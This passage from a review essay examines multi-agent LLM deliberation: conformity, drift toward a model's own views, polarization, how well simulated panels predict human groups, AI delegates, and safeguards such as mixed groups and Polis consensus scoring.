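Agents in the minority also switch easily to the majority's view. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) found that lone dissenters were the most likely to adopt the group's answer when they reflected afterward. In experiments on people, having one ally removes most of the pressure to conform, but agents in the minority usually switched even when they had an ally. The agent that spoke first also had an outsize influence on the group's decision, though less so when opinions were more diverse. Rerunning the discussion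 with a different first speaker would show how much the decision depends on who speaks first.

### Groups that accept more harm

The clearest case of drift comes from *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. The agents had names but no personas or assigned views. They rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Some agents gave their ratings alone, while others first discussed the dilemma for six rounds in groups of two or three copies of the same model, with instructions to seek consensus, and then gave a private rating.

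The groups were more accepting than a model alone of directly harming someone to help more people, such as pushing one person to save five. The odds that a rating would exceed any given level were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for solo models. For example, if half of the solo ratings were above 3, about 64 percent of the group ratings would be. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch.

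In one published discussion, two agents considered whether a parent may hand over one child to a murderer to save the other. The first agent gave a rating of 2 and the second a 3. The first then moved to 4, the second to 5, and the first to 5. Each agent praised the other's reasoning and added another reason for leniency. If the two opening ratings count as the starting point, the mean rose from 2.5 to 5, crossing the neutral point at 4, whereas group polarization would have pushed it down toward 1.

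The average increase does not show whether this happened in most dilemmas. Sorting the dilemmas by their solo ratings would help, because polarization should lower the ratings that start below 4 and raise those that start above 4, while drift should raise both.

Discussion may not be the only cause, either. An agent alone answered once, while an agent in a group reconsidered the dilemma over six rounds, which might have changed its answer even without discussion. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes a design by Hao and colleagues that addresses this problem by comparing models that only reflected on their own answers, models that saw others' positions, and models that also saw others' reasoning. Without the reflection-only condition, researchers cannot tell how much of the change comes from the other agents.

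People also accept such sacrifices more readily in groups, which a recent study of human groups attributes to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues think the models differ from people and from each other, but their explanation is unsettled. They report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people they know, but their estimates for the individual models mostly indicate less impartiality. The estimates also show five of the six models becoming more willing to cause direct harm.

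A company cannot assume that a panel of copies of a model would give the same moral advice as the model alone. A chatbot trained on the panel's verdicts might learn to accept more harm than the original model did.

### A direct test of polarization

Liu and colleagues based the simulation described earlier on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiments with French students. Each group of four participants ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash or Gemma 4 26B, and their profiles gave them starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average shift across 24 groups was only −.09, slightly toward the middle.

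The shifts had a standard deviation of .56, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −.33 to +.15 for the mean shift. On the same scale, the French students moved .28 points further in their initial direction on de Gaulle and .48 on Americans. Both shifts are above the interval, so polarization of that size is unlikely, at least with these models and instructions.

However, the result depends on details of the setup. In earlier trials with the same starting ratings, groups moved .58 points toward the center, a P of about −.10. In the main experiment, one wording of the participants' profiles produced an average shift of −.44. None of these figures suggests polarization, but they range from almost no movement to considerable moderation.

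The models seem to have reached agreement by compromise. In 21 of the 24 groups, the final average was between 1 and 2, close to the initial 1.5. The discussions were also very short, with an average of 2.5 speaking turns for four participants, so there was little room for new arguments.

Drift toward the models' own views could also have hidden some polarization. All the groups started on the positive side, so polarization would have made them more positive. If the models favored the negative side, drift would have moved the groups the other way, and the two movements may have canceled out. Liu and colleagues could check this by adding groups that start at 0, −1, −2 and −3.

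### When a small bias becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from physics to explain how a group can turn a slight bias into near-unanimity. Each agent chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1, then sees other agents' choices and chooses again. The average choice, m, is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone picks the first option. For a question with no correct answer, the equation is

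m(next) = tanh[(λzm + b) / T]

plus a random error that shrinks as agents see more of the others' answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The other symbols are:

- λ, how strongly each visible answer pulls an agent toward it
- z, the average number of other agents whose answers an agent sees
- b, the model's own bias toward the first option
- T, the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random as it rises

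Because tanh(x) is almost equal to x when x is small, each round multiplies the lean of a nearly even group by about λz/T. The effect of social influence fades if this factor is below 1, but if it is above 1, the lean grows every round until almost the whole group agrees.

The table applies the equation to a large group, where the random error is negligible. The bias is slight (b/T = .05), so an agent that saw nobody else's answer would choose the model's favored option about 52 percent of the time.

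| Initial share choosing the favored option | Final share when λz/T = .5 | Final share when λz/T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 8% |
| 50% | 55% | 94% |
| 60% | 55% | 94% |

When conformity is weak, every group drifts to the same point, slightly on the model's side. When conformity is strong, the outcome depends on where the group starts. An evenly divided group moves almost all the way to the model's favored option, but a group that starts at 30 percent polarizes against the model's bias, moving further in its own initial direction to 8 percent. With these numbers, the tipping point is a starting share of about 45 percent. The same model can therefore produce drift in one simulation and polarization in another, depending on how strongly the agents conform and where their personas start.

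Okawa tested the theory on eleven models from the GPT-4.1, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the main tests, the agents had no personas and made their own first choices, though Okawa could add a bias of adjustable strength toward one option. They chose between two meaningless symbols or assigned tasks to either Jane or John. Groups turned weak biases into near-unanimity within a few rounds at low temperatures, but did so much less at higher ones. Similar patterns appeared when GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing investments concentrated on American companies, and when GPT-3.5 agents judging pairs of answers favored those written by GPT-3.5.

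Low temperature can also produce agreement without social influence, because the equation divides the bias by T as well. If b is .1, isolated agents each choose the favored option 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at .1. The better evidence for social influence is that bias grew after the first round, when the agents had seen each other's answers.

Okawa's estimates of conformity also complicate the explanation. On the task with Jane and John, DeepSeek V3 conformed most, and the Llama models also conformed. The GPT models had negative estimates, meaning that these models tended to move away from the majority. According to the equation, such agents should dampen a bias, yet GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the models in which Okawa found near-unanimity. For that model, the agents' individual bias at low temperature may explain more of the agreement than conformity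 does.

### Larger groups

If every agent sees everyone else's answers, adding agents increases z and can push a group over the threshold. With λ at .1 and a temperature of .8, for example, the group crosses it once each agent sees more than eight others. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that group size also matters when agents meet only in pairs.

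Their agents played a naming game. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. They had no personas, so their first choices reflected the model's own preference.

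An agent with this memory can be in only 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely the model was to choose each word in each state, then used those probabilities to run the games without calling the model again. This let them simulate groups of thousands of agents. The table shows results for GPT-4o, which had no initial preference between "White" and "African".

| Agents in the group | Groups that agreed on "African" |
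|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out and a slight but consistent bias decides the outcome every time. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Interaction could reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more converged on "gay". The four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Testing one agent, or even a small group, may therefore give the wrong prediction for a large panel.

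The agents played a game with points for matching rather than discussing values, whereas real panels would exchange arguments. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents briefly justified their choices. Larger groups again became more predictable, but more testing is needed to establish whether preferences also reverse.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no effect of group size in discussions among GPT-4o-mini agents. In each of 30 scenarios, 80 percent of the agents had a persona that privately opposed a policy, and the rest supported it. The conformity rate stayed between 55 and 65 percent in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40. But the opponents were instructed to share their thoughts "while fitting in", which may have mattered more than the number of other agents. The range of sizes was also much narrower than in the naming game.

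### Views that no persona held

Agents with no initial preference agreed on the same word every time, and agents with a preference sometimes agreed on the opposite. Both can happen because a model's first answer does not show how it will respond to what others say.

Suppose an agent with no experience chooses A or B equally often. After hearing A, it chooses A 80 percent of the time, but after hearing B, it chooses B only 70 percent of the time. If half the messages in one round are A, 55 percent will be A in the next (.5 × .8 + .5 × .3). The share then rises to 57.5 percent and eventually settles at 60 percent. The group moves toward A because all the agents share the same asymmetry, even though each began neutral.

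Personas do not remove this problem. A persona can set a participant's opening position, but the same model still generates every participant's response to the arguments. If the model treats arguments for refusing a request as slightly more convincing, all the participants will tend to move toward refusal.

The averaging model from earlier can represent this with one addition. Suppose the shared model's own view is .80. In each round, every participant moves 30 percent of the way to the group's average and also 10 percent of the way to .80:

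x(next) = .6x + .3(group average) + .1(.80)

| Starting views | Mean before | Mean after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| .30, .35, .40, .45, .50 | .40 | .56 |
| .50, .55, .60, .65, .70 | .60 | .68 |

In the first group, no member starts above .50, but all five end at about .56. Ordinary averaging could not take them outside their original range. The model's view has the same effect as a stubborn, unlisted extra member.

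The two groups are mirror images, so the earlier formulas apply. Drift is .12, and polarization is negative, at −.04, because the groups moved closer together. A researcher who ran only the second group would find a P of .08, the same as for the French students who discussed Americans, and might conclude that the simulation had reproduced human polarization. Testing whether simulations predict human discussions requires comparing them with real groups. The participants' agreement also would not be strong evidence that their answer was right, because their judgments are not independent.

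This invented example shows why varied personas are not enough to prevent a shared bias, although the pull toward a model's own view may not be constant. Asking the model the same question without a persona may reveal part of that bias, but the naming game suggests that some of it appears only when models interact.

### A few agents that never change

A stubborn member can also be a visible participant. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave personas to 104 agents and connected each to an average of six others in a network. They instructed a few of the agents to take an extreme position and never change it.

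In a simulated election, five extremist agents promoted an outsider candidate and claims that the vote was rigged. Before the agents interacted, average answers to six questions ranged from 1.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The ordinary agents then moved toward the extremists by an average of 2.7 to 2.8 points when they ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they moved 2.5 points in the first round but then mostly moved back, ending 0.7 points from where they started.

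Chen and colleagues varied the number of extremists in a simulated financial crisis, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. It made almost no difference.

| Extremists among 104 agents | Ordinary agents' average movement toward them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 2.76 |

In the simulation, the ordinary agents moved about 81 percent of the way to the extremist position in five rounds, whether there was one extremist or ten. Simple averaging cannot explain this. If the ordinary agents had adopted the average of the whole population in each round, one extremist would have moved them about 5 percent of the way, and ten would have moved them about 40 percent.

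The network may have spread a single extremist's messages to nearly everyone, or the agents might have become alarmed about a financial crisis even without extremists. Chen and colleagues compared the final opinions with a survey taken before any interaction, not with a population that interacted without extremists. Their opinion results therefore can't be used to separate the extremists' influence from the model's own drift.

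These shifts also differ from group polarization. In a simulated epidemic, average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to about 2.3, crossing the midpoint of 4, so the population ended up leaning the opposite way from how it began. Chen and colleagues call the share of answers near either end of the scale the "polarization rate", which can be high because nearly everyone has moved to the same end. In the election, this rate reached 77 to 79 percent with the three models that shifted most.

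Their experiment with the prisoner's dilemma is more convincing because it included a comparison without extremists. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4 percent of the time without extremists and 83.0 percent of the time when some agents always betrayed their partners. Five such agents among 104 would by themselves lower the rate only to about 90.8 percent, so the others must have cooperated less too. Running the opinion scenarios without extremists as well would show whether one extremist can move a hundred other agents.

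## Whether simulated discussions predict human ones

A simulated deliberation can replace a human one only if it reproduces where people start, which arguments they raise, how far they move and how much they still disagree afterward. Matching one of these doesn't guarantee matching the others. In the invented example about jokes on religion, five people moved from a mean of .65 to .78. A simulation whose agents all started at .78 and stayed there would match the final mean but show no polarization and no disagreement.

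How closely a simulated discussion must match a human one depends on its use. A researcher studying how often groups polarize needs simulated groups whose results vary as real groups' results do, but no simulated group has to match a particular real one. An AI delegate, however, has to match the particular person it represents.

### A simulation of foreign-policy groups

In November 2026, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had published in 2022. In the human version, 760 people decided alone, 1,658 discussed in 406 groups of equals, and 1,555 formed 365 groups in which advisers counseled a leader who made the decision. They faced three tasks:

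- Choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Some people read about lives saved and others about lives lost.
- Judge whether an adversary had caused a sinking on purpose. The number of deaths varied.
- Rate a trade proposal. Its supposed author, such as China, varied.

Zhu and colleagues replaced each group member with an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each agent's persona came from a real respondent's survey answers, but not necessarily those of the person it replaced. The simulated groups had the same sizes, roles and scenarios as the human ones, but not the same mix of views.

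The simulation correctly predicted which way a change of wording would move decisions in five of six comparisons (three tasks, each with two kinds of group). Random guessing would do at least that well 11 percent of the time. In three of the six, the size of the effect differed significantly between people and agents. The simulation also failed to predict who would respond most strongly. Of 108 such comparisons among individuals, six showed a significant pattern for people and eleven for agents, but none were significant for both.

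These results are weak evidence on whether the simulation captured the effect of discussion. Kertzer and colleagues had found that discussion did not significantly weaken the biases people showed when they decided alone. A forecaster could therefore have predicted most of the group results from the individual ones, and agents that hardly changed their answers during discussion would have reproduced them too.

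The disagreement that remains after discussion is a more demanding test. The table gives the average variance of members' final answers within a group, on a scale from 0 to 1. A unanimous group scores 0, and a group of five that splits 4–1 between two options scores .20.

| Task and kind of group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Saving lives, equals | .130 | .203 |
| Saving lives, leader and advisers | .142 | .178 |
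| Sinking, equals | .037 | .021 |
| Sinking, leader and advisers | .036 | .015 |
| Trade proposal, equals | .042 | .013 |
| Trade proposal, leader and advisers | .042 | .012 |

The agents disagreed more than people about the first task and much less about the other two. Part of the difference on the first task may come from the questionnaire, because people in groups of equals who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's decision instead of their own. But advisers gave their own judgments, and agents disagreed more than people there too. The figures cover only 879 of 1,619 eligible pairs of groups, mainly because the others included an agent whose final answer the researchers could not code.

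In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, agents rarely changed their positions. In one group of five, four preferred to save 200 people for certain, and the fifth, whose persona was comfortable with risk, preferred the gamble. After seven rounds, all five held the same positions, but the four had gone from tentative support to impatient calls to "finalize" the decision. The researchers conclude that discussion tended to strengthen initial leanings.

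That resembles group polarization, but the study did not measure it. The researchers selected the transcripts, and agents gave private answers only after the discussion. The task also had just two options, so a group that splits 4–1 both before and after the discussion has a P of 0, even if the four become more insistent.

### Agents that agree too easily

Other simulations have the opposite problem and produce too much agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) simulated 100 human groups that had worked on a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51 percent ended in full agreement. Simulations of those groups with DeepSeek V4 Flash ended in full agreement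 85 percent of the time in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode.

Conformity explains only part of the agreement among simulated agents. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other, agreement fell from 87 to 31 percent in the chat mode, but only from 100 to 91 percent in the reasoning mode. The reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer independently. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 99 percent of the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

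*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison to disputes about values than puzzles do, because such disputes may have no correct answer. In the study, 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four each discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants rated their group's statement privately, chatted in pairs until they had talked with every other member, and then rated it privately again. The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each participant, an agent given the person's demographic details, initial rating, written reasons and first post. Groups of twins converged much more than the human groups did.

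Some of this convergence may come from how readily chatbots change their stance, which also shows in one-to-one conversations. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots that discussed an issue with a person shifted their stance by 1.2 scale points. The people they talked to shifted only .12 points more than a control group that read static statements, and the difference was not significant. A group of such chatbots would converge quickly because every member would shift toward the others.

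Zhu and colleagues' agents may have held out because their prompts told them to stay in character, to disagree as well as agree, and to point out mistakes. Their personas also described attitudes toward risk, which suggested an answer to the question about saving lives. When discussing the sinking, by contrast, all five agents in one group took the phrase "without further information" as a reason for caution, so they had little to disagree about. Shao also found that prompts designed to keep agents in their roles reduced excess agreement but did not eliminate it.

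The amount of disagreement in a simulation therefore depends partly on settings the developer chooses. Developers can adjust those settings until the simulation matches the result of a past human experiment, but they have no result to match for a question people have not yet discussed.

### Facts that disappear from the discussion

Two groups can reach the same level of agreement even if one combines its members' information and the other drops it. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (June 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tracked what happened to information in discussions of 710 personal moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 public issues in the news. They broke the background to each issue into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change someone's judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no, and the agents then talked for three rounds.

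The table gives the approximate share of these critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned, in groups where all agents could read each other's messages.

| Model | Dilemmas, round 1 | Dilemmas, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 78% | 92% | 72% |

Groups of agents, including those that passed messages along a chain or a tree, lost between 22 percent and just over 72 percent of the critical facts after three rounds. Discussion caused most of the loss, at least for GPT-4.1, whose agents lost 68 percent of the critical facts on news issues over three rounds with interaction and 19 percent without it.

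A fact missing from the last round's messages may still have influenced an agent's opinion. People also leave out a lot, as the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues showed. Wan and colleagues had no human groups discussing the same facts, so their results can't show that agents lose more facts than people would. Agents and people may leave facts out in different ways, though. The agents stated nearly all their facts at first and then stopped mentioning them, while the people in the hiring groups never mentioned most of what they privately knew about the best candidate.

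The researchers also tried to measure whether the loss led to worse judgments. They chose dilemmas on which human annotators agreed and a single model with all the facts gave the right answer. Groups got 19 percent of these wrong. This figure overstates the harm because the researchers had excluded the cases in which discussion could have corrected the single model's mistake.

To track disagreement, Wan and colleagues used entropy:

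H = −(p ln p + q ln q)

Here p and q are the shares of agents answering yes and no. (This H is not the measure of homogenization.) A 3–2 split scores .67, a 4–1 split .50 and a unanimous group 0. Entropy fell steadily over the three rounds and ended much lower than in real discussions on social media. Like the group agreement score from the Habermas Machine experiments, entropy cannot be used to detect polarization, because it changes by the same amount whether a group unites behind its initial majority or its initial minority.

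Telling agents to be stubborn kept entropy much higher but hardly changed how many facts the groups kept. A simulated panel can therefore look properly divided while its members argue from very little information. On news issues, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 percent of the critical facts, compared with 36 percent for groups that combined three GPT versions. Most of this advantage may come from including better models rather than from diversity, because the three single-model groups in the table kept an average of 56 percent.

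### Personas that slip and personas that exaggerate

A simulated person also has to remain the same person throughout the discussion, and early models were poor at this. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave agents Republican or Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Most of the reported results came from GPT-3.5. The researchers also created an agent described only as "You are an American" and treated its view as the model's own. Agents from both parties drifted toward that view, even when the American agent was not in the debate.

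Pairs of Republican agents became more moderate, the opposite of what Hobolt and colleagues found among English party supporters. To test whether the model's own view was responsible, Taubenfeld and colleagues retrained a small model, Mistral 7B, to lean toward one party. The agents then moved toward the new view, although their personas had not changed. Because the researchers changed the model's view directly, this is stronger evidence of its influence than the original shift alone.

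*Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), the study in which the first agent to speak had an outsize influence, also found stranger failures with GPT-3.5. The agents played people of different nationalities discussing international relations. In debates, agents claimed a nationality other than their own in 3 percent of messages, and 16 percent of final opinions matched neither the agent's initial view nor anything said in the debate. Both problems were less common when agents were told to collaborate than when they were told to stand by their opinions.

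Newer models still drift, but less uniformly. Wan and colleagues found that the group's final majority matched, on 59 to 76 percent of issues, the answer the model gave when asked directly, depending on the model and the format. Chance could explain a match on half of the yes-or-no questions, so the model's own view has a clear but limited influence. In Shao's simulations, agents kept their initial answer only 35 percent of the time in the chat mode and 17 percent in the reasoning mode. GPT-4o agents with detailed personas mostly kept theirs, so a persona's stability may depend as much on the task and the prompt as on the model's age.

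Making an agent reason more about its persona can introduce a different error. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (April 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini agents imitate real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare. In each round of reasoning, an agent proposed several actions, scored how well each fit the person's values, and kept the best. The researchers then used the agents' behavior to estimate ten values, such as security and benevolence, on a scale from −1 to +1, and compared these estimates with the real users' values.

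| Rounds of reasoning | Spread of values, relative to real users | How much further the average was from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107% | .007 |
| 1 | 76% | .058 |
| 2 | 65% | .084 |
| 4 | 59% | .079 |
| 8 | 51% | .091 |

More reasoning pushed the averages toward the ends of the scale and made the simulated population less varied. In a small test that suggests why, GPT-4o played a computer professional who strongly valued self-direction, moderately valued pleasure, and had just had an exhausting day. It chose the gym over a meal, a bar or sleep in 93 percent of trials, whereas a real person with those values would sometimes go home.

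The figures in the table are averages, and results for individual values varied widely. After eight rounds, the spread for benevolence was only 1 percent of the human level, while the spread for conformity was still 126 percent.

These agents never talked to each other, yet they shifted outward by .084 on a two-unit scale between zero and eight rounds. That shift is equivalent to a P of about .04, close to what many human discussions produce. Developers who let agents reason about their personas before each message could easily mistake this exaggeration for group polarization. A reflection-only condition, like the one in Hao and colleagues' design, would distinguish the two effects.

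### Delegates for real people

An AI delegate represents a real person, who can say whether it got their view right. *Habermolt* describes a public platform that had hosted 140 deliberations by May 2026. Each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent checks the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses, joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It also ranks proposed group statements and may write one itself. If a user instead directs the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the topic.

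The developers measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were to each other, since delegates that fall back on the model's own view should write alike. They did not ask users how well the opinions matched their own. Similarity averaged .745 (1 means identical) for opinions written from notes alone and .649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

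This suggests that delegates can make a group look more united before deliberation begins. The evidence is indirect, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who take the time for an interview may hold more distinctive views. Similarly worded opinions can also reflect different positions, and a distinctive opinion can still misstate the person's view. Habermolt's developers cite a stricter standard, proposed by Jarrett and colleagues in 2025, which requires a delegate to lead to the same outcome the group would have reached if the person had taken part.

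When users disagree with their delegate, they can edit or withdraw its opinion, or ask it to write another. The platform then recalculates which group statement wins. It also emails each user weekly about an action that may have misrepresented them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted opinions revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked, so the low revision rate is not evidence that the delegates were accurate.

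A correction usually updates the agent's notes, which affects its future opinions but not those it has already submitted on similar questions. The platform also doesn't record whether the user was correcting a mistake or had changed their mind, which makes polarization harder to measure. If an agent reports .60 for someone whose view was always .80, and the person corrects it, the recorded change is the same as if the deliberation had persuaded them. Asking users which of the two happened, as the developers suggest, would distinguish these cases.

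### The case for simulating anyway

Simulation is cheap. Zhu and colleagues estimate that running all three tasks with 771 groups costs about $980, or 42 cents per discussion, which makes the reruns that Leike suggested affordable. Researchers can also repeat a discussion with one thing changed, such as who speaks first, which they can't do with people who remember the first attempt. Both are advantages for studying how models behave.

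Averaging many runs does not correct a bias that every run shares. Suppose a simulation's predictions have a bias of .05 and individual runs vary around that with a standard deviation of .10. The typical error (the root mean square) is .11 for one run, .051 for the average of 100 runs, and .050 for the average of 10,000.

Defenders of simulation can reply that human samples are biased too, and that researchers still learn a lot from unrepresentative volunteers. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison and tested it on the experiments with individuals. They combined simulated answers with a quarter of the human data and compared the estimated effects with those from the full human data. The average error was .085, compared with .086 for the quarter of the human data alone. When the human sample overrepresented some kinds of people, adding simulated answers reduced the error in only 41 percent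 of trials. The researchers recommend using simulation to choose which experiments to run with people, and the evidence supports this use better than replacing those experiments.

Training can make simulations more realistic. Chuang and colleagues trained three small models on their human discussions and brought convergence closer to the human level, including on topics left out of the training data, but errors remained in how opinions changed. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on real users' behavior and added a separate program to choose among its proposed actions. The average spread of values came within about 1 percent of the human level, but the model predicted a user's star rating correctly only 47 percent of the time. A simulated population can therefore have realistic variety even if many of its members don't match the people they represent. Such a population may be good enough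 for estimating how often groups polarize, but not for providing a delegate to represent a particular person.

Some uses of simulated discussions need much less accuracy than others. Trainee moderators can practice on a simulated group, and organizers can use one to look for arguments their briefing left out. In these cases people judge the output themselves, and an argument may be worth hearing even if no real participant would have raised it. Using a simulated verdict to decide how a chatbot should behave requires more accuracy, because the verdict's authority depends on how closely it matches what people would have decided.

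Researchers could use Chuang and colleagues' data to test directly whether simulations predict polarization. People were assigned to groups at random, so if opinion on a topic was evenly split, all four members would start on the same side in about one group out of eight. That would give about 87 like-minded groups among the 697, and more if opinion was lopsided. Researchers could calculate P for the like-minded groups, the mixed groups, and the digital twins of both. This would show whether the simulation predicted polarization only where people actually polarized, which comparing average opinions cannot show.

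## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Developers of AI systems that run discussions of values can choose among several safeguards against polarization. Most come from research on people talking without AI, and researchers have seldom tested them one at a time. The table compares the strength of the evidence that each safeguard reduces polarization, not whether people like it or feel better represented.

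| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces polarization | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | Good: direct comparisons with like-minded groups | A small minority cannot be well represented in every group |
| Balanced outside information | Moderate: part of a package that works | Somebody has to decide what counts as balanced |
| Private ballots and no forced consensus | Weak: part of the same package, but groups also polarize without a joint decision | The group may not produce a single answer |
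| Missing viewpoints raised during the discussion | Weak: one promising experiment with four groups | The developer influences which arguments people hear |
| Critique round | None, though it gives the minority more influence on the text | More of people's time |
| Independent first answers and different models in simulations | Indirect | More setup, and different models may share a bias |

### Building the safeguards into a system

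To create mixed groups, a platform can ask for everyone's private view first, then randomly assign people from each side to every group. Ordinary random assignment works less well when opinion is lopsided. If 80 percent of participants lean the same way, about a third of random groups of five will contain only one side (.8⁵ + .2⁵ = .33). If 20 of 100 participants are dissenters, spreading them evenly puts one in each group, who may find it hard to speak up. Putting two in each of ten groups gives every dissenter an ally but leaves the other ten groups one-sided.

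People also find it harder to reach decisions in mixed groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, whose members chose cultural projects to fund, first in like-minded groups and then in mixed ones. In the like-minded round, 83 percent found it easy to reach a decision, compared with 65 percent in the mixed round. The share who thought the decisions reflected their preferences fell from 76 to 55 percent. Everyone did the mixed round second, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

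An AI system can provide balanced information by showing everyone the same briefing, drawn from documents that advisers from opposing sides have checked. Deliberative Polls combine balanced briefings with other measures and mostly avoid polarization. Sunstein argued in 2000 that the effort to provide balance should itself shrink large majorities, because it gives each side similar space regardless of its support. In a British poll, the share of participants who believed that stiffer sentences work fell from 78 to 65 percent. But in another poll, a 70 percent majority for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support grew to 85 percent, so balance does not always push opinion toward an even split.

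Organizers can't include every view, and Sunstein thinks they needn't try, because people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which is right. Reasonableness is a workable standard for a panel of human advisers who have to defend their choices, but it is less reassuring if a language model selects the views by itself.

Private ballots are the easiest safeguard to build. The system collects ratings before and after the discussion, hides running totals, and lets the group finish with a list of agreements and disagreements. Sunstein expects less polarization when members don't have to sign a joint decision, but cites an experiment by Teger and Pruitt in which people polarized after merely seeing each other's views. The like-minded English groups also polarized without a joint decision. A company that needs one rule for its chatbot could use the median of the final private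 ratings, and publish the median of the first ones beside it to show how far the discussion moved people.

A facilitator can compare the conversation with arguments from a representative survey and raise the ones that are missing. It should also say how common each view is, or a group may mistake an opinion held by 2 percent of the public for the main alternative. The Delft experiment gives some reason to try this. But whoever compiles the list of arguments gains influence over the discussion, and people may ignore an argument because an AI posted it, as one senior did in the Korean experiment.

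A developer can also add a critique round like the Habermas Machine's, which gave the minority more weight in the statements than its share of the group, though opinion still moved toward the majority. The machine's developers point out in their reassessment for the Knight First Amendment Institute that changing the voting rule could also amplify minority voices. A voting rule has the advantage that anyone can inspect it, whereas nobody set the extra weight that the critiques produced. With either method, someone has to decide how much extra weight is fair.

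In a simulated panel, every agent should answer alone before reading the others' messages, and the developer should keep those answers because discussion can erase much of their variety, as Shao's simulations showed. Running the agents on different underlying models addresses biases that all copies of one model share. The naming game showed that when a panel uses only one model, that model's habits may appear to be a collective judgment.

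That is a good reason to mix models, but it does not show that mixing reduces polarization. A direct test would measure drift and polarization in one-model and mixed-model panels with the same personas and starting views.

### Multiplying agreement across clusters

A system that selects statements can also resist a one-sided majority by changing how it counts support. Polis is an open-source platform on which people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, many of them written by other participants. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) lists Anthropic and governments in several countries among Polis's users. Polis groups participants who vote alike into clusters, then uses the clusters to find statements with broad support.

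The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis scores a statement. For each cluster, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together.

| | Agreement in the cluster of 80 | Agreement in the cluster of 20 | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 10% | 78% | .095 |
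| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | .49 |

Statement A wins a simple vote count, but Statement B's product is about five times as high. The smaller cluster counts as much as the larger one, so even a few united opponents can keep a statement's score low.

In practice, Polis estimates each cluster's agreement as

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

This prevents a few votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 100 percent. If everyone in the example votes, A's score becomes .13 and B's .47, which leaves their order unchanged.

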